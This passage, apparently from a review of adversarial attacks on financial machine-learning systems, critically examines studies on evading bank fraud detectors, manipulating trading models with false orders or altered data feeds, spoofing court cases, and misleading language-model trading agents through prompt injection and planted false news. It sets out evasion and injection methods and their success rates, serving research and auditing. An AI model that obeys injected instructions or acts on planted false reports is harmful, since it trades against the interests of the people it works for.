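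The test was easier for the program than real fraud would be, because it got an immediate answer each time, the detector never changed, and every field was a number. But a real bank would have to let more payments through, so the test may have been harder in that respect. Lunghi and colleagues balanced their data so that fraud was as common as honest payment, and at the reported precision the forest would flag roughly 4% of honest payments, several times what the staff in Carminati's study could inspect.

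The European results are hardest to interpret because the fields are anonymised. The researchers chose at random which fields the attacker could control, so the results show how losing control of a field affects an attacker's success, but not which payments a thief could make. They say FRAUD-RLA is not an immediate threat to any real system, partly because real payments include categorical fields and banks limit how often a card can be used.

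### Attackers who know the customer's history

A thief who infects a customer's computer can see much of the information that FRAUD-RLA lacks. In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) tested BankSealer against an attacker with this advantage. BankSealer builds a spending profile for each customer and ranks new transfers by risk for the bank's analysts.

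Their attacker knew the customer's entire history and how BankSealer works. The attack chose the amount and time of each transfer to steal as much as possible while keeping the predicted risk low. The researchers inserted about 100 of these frauds into a month of real transfers from a large Italian bank. The riskiest 1% of the ranking contained 19% of them, compared with 81% of an ordinary mix of simulated frauds. The riskiest 5%, about 3,000 transfers, contained all of them. These figures are for customers with enough history to profile. When the researchers included customers with little history, analysts had to read the top 11% to find every fraud.

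Two years later, Carminati and colleagues tested a less informed attacker. This attacker had one month of the victim's transactions (18 on average) and an older dataset from the same bank. The attacker trained a substitute fraud detector on the older dataset and submitted only the payments the substitute accepted. In the scenario below, the attacker planned 20 payments from each victim's account, and the substitute accepted about 12.

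| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught before the attack | Submitted payments that escaped | Victims for whom the bank caught a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% | 93% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% | 44% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 54% | 100% |
| BankSealer | 11.5% | 95% | 6% |

(The active learning system combines an unsupervised anomaly detector with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback.)

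The random forest missed most of the fraudulent payments but flagged at least one for 93% of victims. An attacker needs every payment to go undetected, because one alarm can lead the bank to the others. If each payment had an independent 85% chance of evading the neural network, about 85% of victims would have had at least one detected payment. The measured share was 44%, so the detections must have been concentrated among some customers, and knowing which ones would presumably help an attacker.

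The BankSealer result is weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness, because BankSealer had caught only 11.5% of ordinary simulated frauds, and about 88% escaped without any special effort to evade it. In another scenario, with fewer and larger payments, 75% of the attacker's payments escaped, which is a smaller share than for the ordinary frauds. Carminati and colleagues explain that they couldn't tune BankSealer as they had the other detectors, so they kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treat foreign transactions as suspicious. The random forest result is more informative, because the forest had caught nearly all the ordinary frauds before the attack.

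Partial knowledge of the detector hardly helped the attacker. When the attacker knew how the bank computed its fields, 85% to 93% of fraudulent payments escaped the neural network, compared with 85% to 89% without that knowledge. An attacker with a complete copy of the detector could discard every payment it would have caught, so all the rest escaped. Even then, the loss depended on the detector. In the costliest scenario, the attacker took 23.2 million euros from accounts protected by logistic regression and 7.7 million from those protected by the random forest.

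Both studies used real customers' transactions but synthetic frauds, because the bank had no labelled frauds to share. In 2018 the researchers knew of no malware that could carry out their attack, and in 2020 they thought the risk of detection and prosecution would deter a real attacker.

### Copying an attack from one model to another

The substitute detector helped because the old data came from the same bank. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler transfer attack on the anonymised European payments. They ran FGSM against a logistic regression, which cut the model's recall from 0.92 to 0.56. They then gave the 36 frauds that had escaped detection to a random forest, and it missed 34 of them.

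No thief could have made the changes behind the 94% transfer rate. FGSM shifted every field by 2.2, including the 28 anonymised combinations of original fields. In the one altered payment the study details, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, the time changed by about two seconds, and one of the combinations went from −0.15 to −2.35. The two models were also trained on the same payments. Without a comparison with random shifts of the same size, it is hard to know whether the forest was sensitive to this particular attack or to any large disturbance.

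The forest's baseline figures are also inconsistent. One table gives its recall as 0.95, while another shows that it detected all 96 frauds.

In the logistic regression test, recall stayed at 0.56 however far the researchers increased the shift. Rounding is a more likely cause than the one Fok and colleagues suggest, which is that FGSM has a maximum effectiveness. A linear score falls by the same amount for each equal increase in ε, so a large enough shift should get every fraud through. But if the model gives a fraud a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, the calculated gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the payment unchanged. An auditor would then be wrong to take 0.56 as the worst possible recall, because it results from a fault in the test.

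### Fraud gangs and linked accounts

Some detectors score an account partly on the accounts it deals with. A graph neural network treats accounts as points and their dealings as links, and combines each account's fields with those of its neighbours. This makes evasion harder for a lone fraudster, who can't edit anyone else's account.

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) simulates gangs that add new accounts to a network so that a detector classifies their existing fraudulent accounts as honest. Earlier attack programs chose the new accounts' fields and links one after the other, and gave every new account the same number of links. The paper's program, MonTi, chooses them all at once and lets the number of links vary. It outperformed the earlier programs on five real networks covering spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud, so the results are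 only indirect evidence about card payments.

Extra accounts help because they can lower the average risk of an account's neighbours. Suppose a detector uses that average, and an account has three neighbours with a risk score of 1, so the average is 1. If the gang links the account to nine new accounts with a risk score of 0.1 each, the average falls to (3 + 0.9)/12, or about 0.33, although the account itself hasn't changed. In FRAUD-RLA's terms, the gang can now control fields that a lone attacker couldn't.

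Attackers who coordinate also need fewer attempts each to learn what works. At the same success rates as before, ten thieves with ten cards each can expect 20 successes in total if they work alone, because none of them reaches 30 attempts. If they share what they learn from every attempt, they can expect 62, the same as the single thief with 100 cards. But a gang has to obtain its accounts, perhaps with false identities, and a cluster of new accounts that deal mostly with each other may attract attention.

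### Can a standard attack measure the risk?

Lunghi and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers can't measure the danger to a fraud detector just by running attacks designed for other systems against it. Fok and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by three of the same researchers for the view that penetration testing appears insufficient against these threats. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

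One objection is that cards cost money, so thieves can't afford the many queries that standard attacks use. Lunghi and colleagues themselves give the best reply, which is that a thief with unlimited cards could use each one once while learning, avoiding the problem of late blocking, and could finish before the model changed. They don't consider an infinite supply realistic, but they ask how many cards would pose a serious threat, and nobody has a good answer.

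Published fraud losses are a poor measure of this kind of attack. Fok and colleagues put British card-fraud losses at 574.2 million pounds in 2020, but the paper they cite for the figure dates from 2018. Lunghi and colleagues put global payment-fraud losses at 9.84 billion dollars in 2011 and 32.39 billion in 2020, citing Merchant Savvy, which is not an official body. Neither total separates losses to thieves who probed a detector from losses to those who simply spent on a stolen card until it stopped working.

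A stronger premise is that a standard attack may set totals computed from past payments to values that no real payment could produce. Carminati and colleagues tested a case in which an insider could enter the totals directly. Their most successful standard attack worked 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of its results transferred to another model. Their main attack avoids this problem by starting with possible payments and calculating the totals from them, so the premise rules out only careless tests.

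Lunghi and colleagues add that thieves can't see many of the fields. Two years later, the same group's FRAUD-RLA defeated the neural network without seeing the customer's or the terminal's history, but it did little better than mimicry against the forest. Whether hidden fields protect a bank seems to depend on its detector, and the bank would have to run an attack to find out. The rarity of fraud, another premise of Lunghi and colleagues, is easier to deal with, because Cartella and colleagues overcame much of that problem by giving the attacks the right threshold.

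Late blocking and model updates are the most serious difficulties, because neither FRAUD-RLA nor the BankSealer studies tested them. In the 100-card example, late blocking reduced the thief's successes by 12 and the model update reduced them by 30. The strongest counterargument is that updates also give an attacker a chance to poison the model, because undetected frauds may enter its training data as honest payments. Carminati's and Lunghi's groups both raise this possibility, but neither measured it.

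These premises are a good reason not to read a laboratory success rate as the chance of a real theft, but a weaker reason not to test. A bank's own testers have the customers' histories, a copy of the model and as many tries as they want, so they can discover that two detectors with the same recall differ greatly under attack. They can't easily discover how many thieves have the cards and patience to exploit the difference. Lunghi and colleagues worry that a bank will be open to the first effective attack if it underestimates the threat, and that if it overestimates the threat, it may give up accuracy for robustness and end up with more false alarms or more ordinary fraud.

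## Trading models that read prices and orders

A trader who wants to mislead a rival's model has less to guess than a card thief, who doesn't know what the bank knows about a stolen card. An exchange sends the same order book to everyone and lets every trader add to it. But someone may accept the trader's order, which commits the trader to the trade, and placing an order to mislead others can be a crime.

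### The order book and its average price

Suppose traders are offering to buy 500 shares at 10.00 and to sell 500 at 10.02. Nobody trades until a buyer accepts 10.02 or a seller accepts 10.00. One way to reduce the whole book to a single number is the size-weighted average price, which weights each price by the number of shares on offer there:

average = Σ (price × shares) / Σ shares

If the best bid is 10.00 for 500 shares and the best offer is 10.02 for 500 shares, the average price weighted by size is (10.00 × 500 + 10.02 × 500) / 1,000 = 10.01. When someone bids for another 500 shares at 10.00, the average becomes (10.00 × 1,000 + 10.02 × 500) / 1,500 = 10.0067. That is a third of a cent lower, although no shares have traded and the best bid and offer prices haven't changed. If the bidder cancels, the average returns to 10.01.

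The average falls because it moves towards whichever side of the book has gained shares, even though extra demand usually pushes a price up. A model that uses this average learns from past data what usually follows such a dip, and an attacker can produce the dip without its usual cause.

### Adding orders to a recorded market

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that use the size-weighted average. They used Nasdaq order books from autumn 2019 to train a linear model, a neural network and an LSTM (a network that carries a memory from one moment to the next) for each of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Each model takes one minute of the average, recorded every hundredth of a second, and predicts whether it will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The three outcomes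 are about equally common, so a random guess is right 33.3% of the time.

A real order stays in the book until someone accepts it, so the researchers couldn't test an attack by adding orders to single snapshots. They built a simulator that keeps each of the attacker's orders in the book at its price. When the recorded data show a trade at that price, the simulator treats the order as filled and removes it. This is a simplification, because exchanges usually fill the oldest orders at a price first, so a late order might remain unfilled after the trade. A bigger limitation is that the other traders' activity is recorded and can't respond to the attack. If the attack misled a real firm's model, the firm would trade differently and change the prices that everyone saw next.

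The size of an attack was measured in three ways. Cost is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, before fees. Capital required is the total price of the attacker's orders if all of them filled. Relative size is the fraction of the shares on the order book that come from the attacker's orders.

The average cost was under a dollar because few orders fill within a minute and prices rise about as often as they fall, so gains and losses nearly cancel out. This average understates the risk. An attacker with $24,000 of Ford orders at $9 a share could end up owning about 2,700 shares, and would then lose $27 for every cent the price fell. Goldblum and colleagues therefore limited their attacks by capital, to $100,000, rather than by average cost.

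The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The gradient attack places orders that increase the model's error, and the random orders are a baseline.

| Stock and model | No attack | Random orders | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Ford, neural network | 36.6 | 33.1 | 7.2 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4 | 35.5 | 21.8 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4 | 35.0 | 19.5 |
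| General Electric, neural network | 36.9 | 33.7 | 9.9 |
| General Electric, LSTM | 35.7 | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2 | 37.5 | 29.0 |
| Nvidia, neural network | 35.7 | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 |

For Ford and General Electric shares, the attacks needed an average of about $10,000 to $35,000 in capital. Random orders did little damage even with more than $2 million, so the choice of orders mattered far more than their value.

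Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180 at the time and traded a fifth as much as Ford's, so an attacker limited to whole shares couldn't make fine adjustments. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that models of such stocks are more robust in general. However, their method computes fractional orders and then rounds them, and a search designed for whole numbers might do better.

### How much a model that is right 35% of the time can lose

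The attack cut the Ford network's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%, but the attacker knew the right answers and targeted only the correct forecasts. Anyone who knows the outcome can do this to a model with no skill. Out of 100 forecasts, the network got about 37 right, and guessing would have got 33. The attack spoiled 29 of the 37, and most of those 29 had been right by luck. The result is good evidence that small orders can change the model's forecasts, but weak evidence that the attack destroyed anything a trader could have used.

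Goldblum and colleagues reply that predicting prices is hard, and that profitable models typically beat the baseline by only a few percentage points. This is a fair defence, because a firm that trades thousands of times a day can profit from a small edge. But the researchers didn't simulate any trading by the models, so nobody knows whether this edge would have covered the costs. The models also forecast the size-weighted average, which is not a price anyone can trade at.

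The edge is uncertain. The researchers tested on 10,000 one-minute samples and put the standard error at no more than 0.5 points. But all the samples for a stock came from the first hour of four trading days, and those four hours contain only about 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes. With that many independent tests, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the two weakest models, at 34.2% and 34.7%, may have had no edge.

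### Orders prepared in advance

The gradient attack also assumes that the attacker knows the model and can see the whole minute before placing the first order. Goldblum and colleagues call this entirely unrealistic and use it only to study the models. Their more realistic attack is a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many different inputs. Here it is a fixed schedule of orders, which the attacker computes from past data and then uses on any later minute:

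minimise Σ loss(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), target) + γ · size(δ)

The sum runs over many recorded minutes xᵢ. δᵢ is the change the schedule makes to minute i after the simulator has carried the orders forward, and the target is the forecast the attacker wants, such as a fall. The last term penalises large orders. The schedule gives each order's distance from the best price rather than a price in dollars, so the attacker can reuse it when prices move.

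The researchers prepared one schedule on the linear Ford model and another on the Ford neural network, then tried both on all three kinds of model. The table shows how often a schedule changed a correct forecast to the one the attacker wanted.

| Ford model under attack | Schedule from the linear model | Schedule from the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Neural network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
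| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The adversarial orders made up only about 1% of the shares on the book. The LSTM resisted the gradient attack best but was the easiest to fool with an order schedule built using another model, probably because its gradients were a poor guide to its weaknesses. An auditor who ran only the gradient attack would have rated it the safest of the three models.

The schedules worked by creating a small peak or dip in the average. The models had apparently learned that such movements tend to reverse, so they forecast a reversal. In one comparison on Ford stock, a schedule without the size penalty made 157 of 341 correct forecasts wrong, using orders that made up 3.8% of the book. A schedule with the penalty made 123 wrong, using orders that made up 0.9% of the book. Goldblum and colleagues report no random baseline for these schedules, so it is unclear how many forecasts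 would have changed under random orders of the same size.

They also didn't measure whether the attacker would have made money. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) measured this in a wholly artificial market with forty investors and one market maker, a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. The market maker adjusts its prices according to which side of the order book holds more shares. The attacker doesn't know that rule, so it trains a substitute model on the public order book and places small orders chosen to mislead the substitute.

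The attack cut the market maker's average profit to 67% of its previous level. A trader who placed orders at random cut it to 71%, so most of the damage came from having extra orders in the market. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, while the other investors' average loss halved from 4,000 to 2,000. Miot concludes that adversarial trading can work in practice, but that is true only in the sense that it can harm the market maker.

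### Changing the data feed

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, reached much higher success rates by assuming a more powerful attacker. A dishonest broker, or an intruder between the broker and the trader, alters the prices on their way to the trader's model. Because the attacker places no orders, the attack needs no capital and carries no risk that someone will fill one.

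Nehemya and colleagues trained three neural networks on one-minute data for companies in the S&P 500 index. From 25 minutes of prices and volumes, each network predicts whether the share price will be higher or lower five minutes later. The networks were right 66% to 68% of the time on new data. The researchers then used 120 samples from three days in January 2018 to compute a universal perturbation that makes a network predict a rise. It changes prices by roughly 0.02%, or about 3.6 cents for a group of shares with an average price of $141.

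Over the next six weeks of data, the networks predicted a rise from the altered inputs more than 92% of the time. The baseline is about 50%, because the researchers chose equal numbers of rises and falls for the test. The effect faded in later weeks and was weakest in early February 2018, when the market dropped sharply. An attack prepared in a calm market apparently works less well during a crash.

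In Nehemya and colleagues' tests on fifteen stocks, random changes of a few cents flipped 16% to 18% of forecasts, and attacks of the same size flipped about 40% to 44%. (The researchers call these misclassified inputs, but a network with 67% accuracy misclassifies a third of its inputs without any attack, so the figures must count changed forecasts.) The random changes moved the share of predicted rises by no more than 2 points, which the researchers take to mean that noise hardly affects the models. But the share moved so little because flips up and down cancelled out.

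A perturbation computed on one network also worked on the other two, with success rates of 93% to 95%. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to the networks sharing the code that prepares their inputs. A rival firm would have its own code and data, so its model might well be less vulnerable.

Control of the feed is a much stronger assumption than the ability to place orders. Unless the broker is dishonest, an attacker has to break into a system first, and a penetration test might find that weakness before an adversarial audit did. A feed attack is also easier to expose in principle, because it leaves the real market unchanged and a trader can compare the feed with the same data bought from a second broker. That comparison would not expose false orders, which are in the real order book and appear in every accurate feed. Nehemya and colleagues suggest comparing feeds but warn that it costs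 money and that feeds often differ slightly for innocent reasons.

Adversarial training worked poorly here. When altered samples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to around 70%, but accuracy on unaltered data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. On loan data, Simonetto and colleagues had protected one of their networks with only a small loss of precision. Price-forecasting models have a weaker pattern to learn from, and making them less sensitive to small changes in the input may also make them miss much of that pattern.

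The two research groups disagree about which stocks are exposed to false orders. Nehemya and colleagues write that the method of Goldblum and colleagues is limited to stocks with little trading, because a busy order book changes before the attacker can finish. Goldblum and colleagues found the cheap, heavily traded stocks easier to attack. But their simulator assumes that every order arrives on time, so it can't show whether an attacker would be fast enough.

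### Spoofing, cancelling and outguessing

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts them, to make other people believe in supply or demand that doesn't exist. The United States banned it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

Suppose a trader bids for 5,000 shares at 10.00, then cancels a minute later. If she wanted the shares but cancelled because bad news about the company came out, this is an ordinary cancellation. If she never wanted them and bid only so that others would pay more for 100 shares she was selling, she was spoofing. The order book shows the same bid and cancellation in both cases. Outguessing a rival differs from spoofing because it involves no false order. For example, she might work out from public trades that a large fund is likely to keep buying all afternoon, buy ahead of it and sell to it later.

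The attack simulated by Goldblum and colleagues is hard to classify as spoofing. It placed many orders at the edges of the order book, where they seldom fill, and the researchers note the resemblance to spoofing. But in the simulator, the orders stay until they fill. A real trader who placed the same orders would be spoofing only if she intended to cancel them before they filled, and a test of the model cannot measure that intent.

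### Two cases in court

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), the London trader Navinder Sarao admitted to spoofing the market for S&P 500 futures. On 10 March 2014 he placed five sell orders with a combined face value of about 140 million dollars, and he cancelled them all nearly an hour and a half later. He admitted that when he placed the orders he already intended to cancel them, and that they were not part of any good-faith attempt to trade. An order can therefore be spoofing even if it stays in the book for more than an hour. Over five years he placed thousands of false orders, used real orders to trade on the market's reaction, and gained at least 12.9 million dollars.

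One of Navinder Sarao's busiest days was 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash". Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he pleaded guilty to charges that he contributed to the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his orders may have contributed. The judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government identify other cheats.

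His main program's orders averaged over 20% of the sell side of the book while it was active that day. The prepared schedules in the Ford experiment needed about 1% of the whole book. The laboratory attack may be more efficient, or real markets may be harder to move than three small models. The plea agreement doesn't identify the traders he misled or describe how they made decisions, so the case proves that false orders can change what others do, but not that they fooled a learned model.

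In the Norwegian case, the supreme court's judgment (Norges Høyesterett, 2012) describes two day traders who independently noticed a weakness in a trading program on the Oslo exchange. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of Interactive Brokers, and acted as a market maker in several thinly traded shares. After any purchase from it, however small, it raised both its buying and its selling price. Each trader bought a large block, made small purchases that pushed the program's prices up, and sold the block back to it at a profit, without relying on cancelled orders. They also did the reverse. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner.

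Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reports the traders' defence that they had worked out how the algorithm would react, and that this wasn't manipulation. The supreme court acquitted them on other grounds, but all five judges found that their conduct fell within the wording of Norway's ban on market manipulation. The trades were real and the men sometimes lost money on them, but they made the small purchases to create a price movement, not to profit from one that would have happened anyway. The judges thought this gave a misleading signal and produced an artificial price.

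Three of the five judges still voted to acquit, on the principle that a court need not punish conduct that falls within a law's wording if lawmakers didn't mean to criminalise it. The leading judge, who wrote that she was in doubt, gave weight to expert evidence that the market accepted such trading. The two men had acted openly, were small traders, and had done little harm to anyone but Timber Hill, which corrected its program. She added that a firm might sensibly choose a simple program and accept occasional losses to clever rivals as a cost of business.

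The two dissenting judges replied that the men's only purpose was to profit from prices they had distorted. A human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the program continued for months, and each time the market showed a false price. The judges also doubted that only Timber Hill was affected, because a manager at another bank had complained to the exchange that swings in one of the shares were disturbing its derivatives.

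The judgment is therefore a weak basis for saying that traders may do what they like to a robot. In the slides *Robotsaken*, Knudsen (2012), who prosecuted the case, stresses the majority's doubt and points to a then-forthcoming European regulation. The case also shows that the distinction between spoofing and outguessing is incomplete, because a trader can move a rival's model with real purchases. Whether that is lawful may depend on how much harm it does and what other traders consider normal.

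An auditor who sent the program purchases of different sizes would have found that ten shares moved its price as much as ten thousand did. A backtest could easily have missed this, because the recorded data may contain no trades that exploited the program in that way.

### What 31% of large orders means

*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) studies orders for bitcoin and ether on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. It reports that 31% of large orders "could spoof the market", which does not mean that 31% were spoofs.

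They trained a small neural network to predict how the price will move in the second after a new order arrives. Then they imagined that whoever placed the order also had 100 dollars' worth of the same currency to trade on the opposite side, and computed

gain = expected cost without the large order − expected cost with it

The costs include the exchange's fees and the risk that someone accepts the large order and leaves the spoofer with an unwanted position. Fabre and Challet call an order suspicious if the gain is above zero. Of about 88 million orders, 8.6 million were worth at least 4,500 dollars, and some 2.7 million of those were suspicious by this definition.

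The 31% figure is a model's estimate of the share of large orders that would have helped a hypothetical spoofer. The calculation doesn't account for whether the trader later cancelled the order or had anything to sell. It counts gains of any size, and on a $100 sale, avoiding the fee for an immediate trade would save five cents. The data contain no trader identities, which Fabre and Challet acknowledge limits what they can detect. They also note that honest market makers place orders at several prices at once.

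The paper cites as support for its method that suspicious orders were larger and further from the best price than others, as earlier studies of spoofing found. But the formula favours such orders by design, since it gives higher scores to orders with a large effect on the predicted price and a low risk of being filled. The price movements that followed are better evidence. In the second after a large suspicious order, the price moved in the direction that would help a spoofer by an average of 0.15 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 0.05 after other large orders. However, honest traders who expect a price rise also place large bids before it, so this difference doesn't prove spoofing.

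The dates are unclear as well. The paper describes a single week of data from December 2022, with the network trained on the first days, but it dates the test orders to December 2024. Either the network was tested on orders placed two years after its training data, or one of the years is a misprint.

Fabre and Challet model orders and costs more realistically than the 2021 attacks did. Goldblum and colleagues reduced the order book to one average and left out fees, while Fabre and Challet track each order's size and distance from the best price and include what a failed attempt costs the spoofer. They also found that large bitcoin orders shifted the predicted price of ether, and that the reverse effect was much weaker. A firm that tested its ether model only with false ether orders could therefore miss the easier way to manipulate it, which is through bitcoin orders. But their aim is to detect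 manipulation, and they don't check whether an order misled another firm's model. Coinbase could check this more easily than outside researchers, because it knows which account placed each order and whether that account was trading on the other side.

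## Trading models that read news and social media

Someone who places a false order risks having to honour it, a trading risk that planting a false news story doesn't carry. Two such stories moved markets before language models traded shares. In 2000 a wire service distributed a fake press release about Emulex, an American maker of networking equipment. The company lost 2.2 billion dollars of market value in 16 minutes, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). On 23 April 2013 a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated 136 billion dollars within three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

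Both hoaxers needed a channel that traders trusted, but a program that reads social media may act on a stranger's post even if no person believes it.

### How text becomes an order

A language-model trading agent is a program that asks a language model what to trade and acts on the reply. It assembles a prompt from its trading policy, recent prices, indicators computed from those prices, its cash and holdings, and the latest news. The model replies in a fixed format:

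(prices, holdings, news) → (buy, sell or hold; number of shares; price at which to take a profit; price at which to cut a loss)

Ordinary code then reads the model's reply and sends the order to a broker. To influence this kind of model, an attacker only has to get a few sentences into the news, whereas misleading a model that reads prices requires working out which small changes in the numbers will have that effect.

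Those sentences can work in two ways. Prompt injection is text that gives the model orders, for example to disregard its trading policy. Information injection is false evidence, such as an invented report that regulators are investigating a company. The model is meant to use news reports as evidence, so it can follow all its instructions and still make the wrong trade. A filter that searches for hidden instructions won't catch an invented report, because the report contains none.

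### Ten thousand decisions on fifteen stocks

*Fake News, Real Crashes*, published in October 2026, compares the two kinds of attack. Wang and Saxena built a 130-line agent around GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. The agent follows price trends and makes each decision with a single call to the model. They tested it on 15 American stocks with 25 false or misleading texts and 20 prompt injections, running each text ten times per stock. Smaller experiments brought the total to about 10,000 decisions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent chose a different action or number of shares than it had without the added text.

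| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| False hard fact about the company | 79.1% |
| Fake panel of price indicators | 64.8% |
| False agreement among several sources | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of indicators | 52.5% |
| Claim that market sentiment has shifted | 50.7% |
| **All information injection** | **61.7%** |
| Prompt injection that claims authority | 22.8% |
| Prompt injection that changes instructions | 16.9% |
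| Prompt injection that bypasses trading rules | 8.9% |
| Prompt injection that misuses tools | 6.7% |
| **All prompt injection** | **13.8%** |

The agent has no tools, so the last kind of prompt injection could not work as intended. Excluding it, the average for prompt injection is 16.2%. The 6.7% still suggests that adding almost any text changes some decisions. When the researchers reran the agent with no added text, none of 150 decisions changed. But they didn't test harmless text of the same length, which would have been a better baseline, and they acknowledge that their figures describe the effect of the whole added block.

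The averages also hide large differences between stocks. Amazon, Netflix and Nebius account for about two thirds of the successful prompt injections, while none succeeded on Apple. The agent's decisions on those three stocks may have been easy to change with any text at all.

This is good evidence that false news easily misleads this agent, but weaker evidence that prompt injection is a minor danger to trading agents in general. The prompt injections were simple and fixed in advance, and the test feed marked added text as adversarial. The researchers later removed that marking for false news but report no result without it for prompt injection. Agents with tools also give an attacker more ways to attack. In a benchmark that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* cites, prompt injection through outside content succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of cases against general-purpose agents built on three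 recent frontier models.

### Credible wording and current position

Two of the false reports, both about executive misconduct, changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks every time. Removing either the source or the signs of urgency from one report cut its success rate from 100% to zero. The claim itself stayed the same, so Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility.

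That conclusion rests on little data. They tested each wording on one stock, five times, at a setting where the model almost always repeats its answer, so five failures are not much stronger evidence than one. One of the details they removed described an official action, which, if true, would itself be evidence. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, two newer models sold every time in response to a report that named no source. Credible wording probably helps an attack succeed, but an auditor shouldn't assume that an agent is safe from plain rumours.

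The agent responded mainly to text about the company it was trading. When the text named a different company, only 7% of decisions changed. The false report still succeeded every time on the three stocks tested when the feed contained up to 240 other headlines, but those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the report.

The agent's planned action mattered at least as much as the wording. The fake indicator panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy. The panel usually pointed to a rise, so it could prompt a new purchase but gave no reason to drop one already planned. False hard facts changed 69% and 100% of decisions in these two situations, respectively.

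Bad news had less effect than good news partly because the agent owned no shares in these tests, so bad news about a stock it wasn't going to buy often left it with nothing to change. In a separate experiment with 22 kinds of event, a false report of good earnings changed 71% of decisions, while a false report of bad earnings changed only 22%.

When the agent owned shares, no attack changed its decision, but this doesn't mean it was robust. It sold whatever it held at the next decision anyway, whether at a profit or a loss, so false bad news could not make it sell. A trend follower that sells every position at the first opportunity is also an odd stand-in for the agents people use.

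### A changed decision is not always a loss

An attack counted as successful if it changed the action or quantity at all, but this broad definition inflated the results less than one might expect. Of 2,730 successful attacks, 95.1% changed the action, and the rest changed the order by at least 67 shares. Of the 543 changed decisions in the experiment with 22 kinds of event, 474 matched the direction of the false news, 60 were cancellations of planned purchases in response to bad news, and only 9 went the wrong way. For vague claims about market sentiment, just 52% of the changed decisions matched the direction of the claim.

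The bigger weakness is that the measure leaves out profit and loss, which also depend on how prices move after an attacker changes the agent's trades. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks, giving the agent $10,000 of its own and another $10,000 of borrowing. A single false report made little difference to the final balance. A run of false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average than with no attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. A run of false bad news left it $309 worse off.

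### Larger models and teams of agents

The researchers chose a small model because news loses its trading value within minutes and private investors want cheap decisions. These reasons are plausible for some users, but the researchers' own agent works from daily prices, so speed hardly matters for it. TradingAgents, the most popular academic design, takes over four minutes per decision and now uses GPT-6 Sol by default.

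They repeated five of the attacks on two larger OpenAI models, with five stocks and three runs each. The table shows the share of decisions that changed. Two of the five attacks were false hard facts, so that type of attack has double weight in the average.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hard fact | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Sentiment claim | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
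| Several sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 65.3% | 44.0% | 45.0% |

GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at resisting false hard facts but much worse at resisting fake indicators. This difference is lost in the averages, from which Wang and Saxena conclude that GPT-5 is no better. Each figure for the other three kinds of attack comes from one text on five stocks, so the ranking could easily change with other texts. GPT-5's answers also vary between runs, so some of its changed decisions may be ordinary variation.

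Another test compared marked and unmarked false news on four small or mid-sized models from three companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the feed marked the false item as adversarial. When the same item appeared as an ordinary headline, 46% of its decisions changed. For the other three models the unmarked figure was between 60% and 72%. An auditor who labels the test material could therefore pass a model that fails in use. (The unmarked item also stood at the top of the feed, so the missing label may not explain the whole difference.)

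Some designs divide the work among several model calls, each playing a role. The researchers tried three arrangements on eight stocks:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Chain: a news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Star: three analysts report to an aggregator, who reports to a trader | 9% |
| Debate: three analysts exchange views twice, then a trader decides | 74% |

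In the debate setup, the analysts tended to converge on the false story, and the trader took their agreement as confirmation. In the star setup, the aggregator weighed the story against the other analysts' reports and passed on a hedged summary. The false claim still appeared in the discussion in every run.

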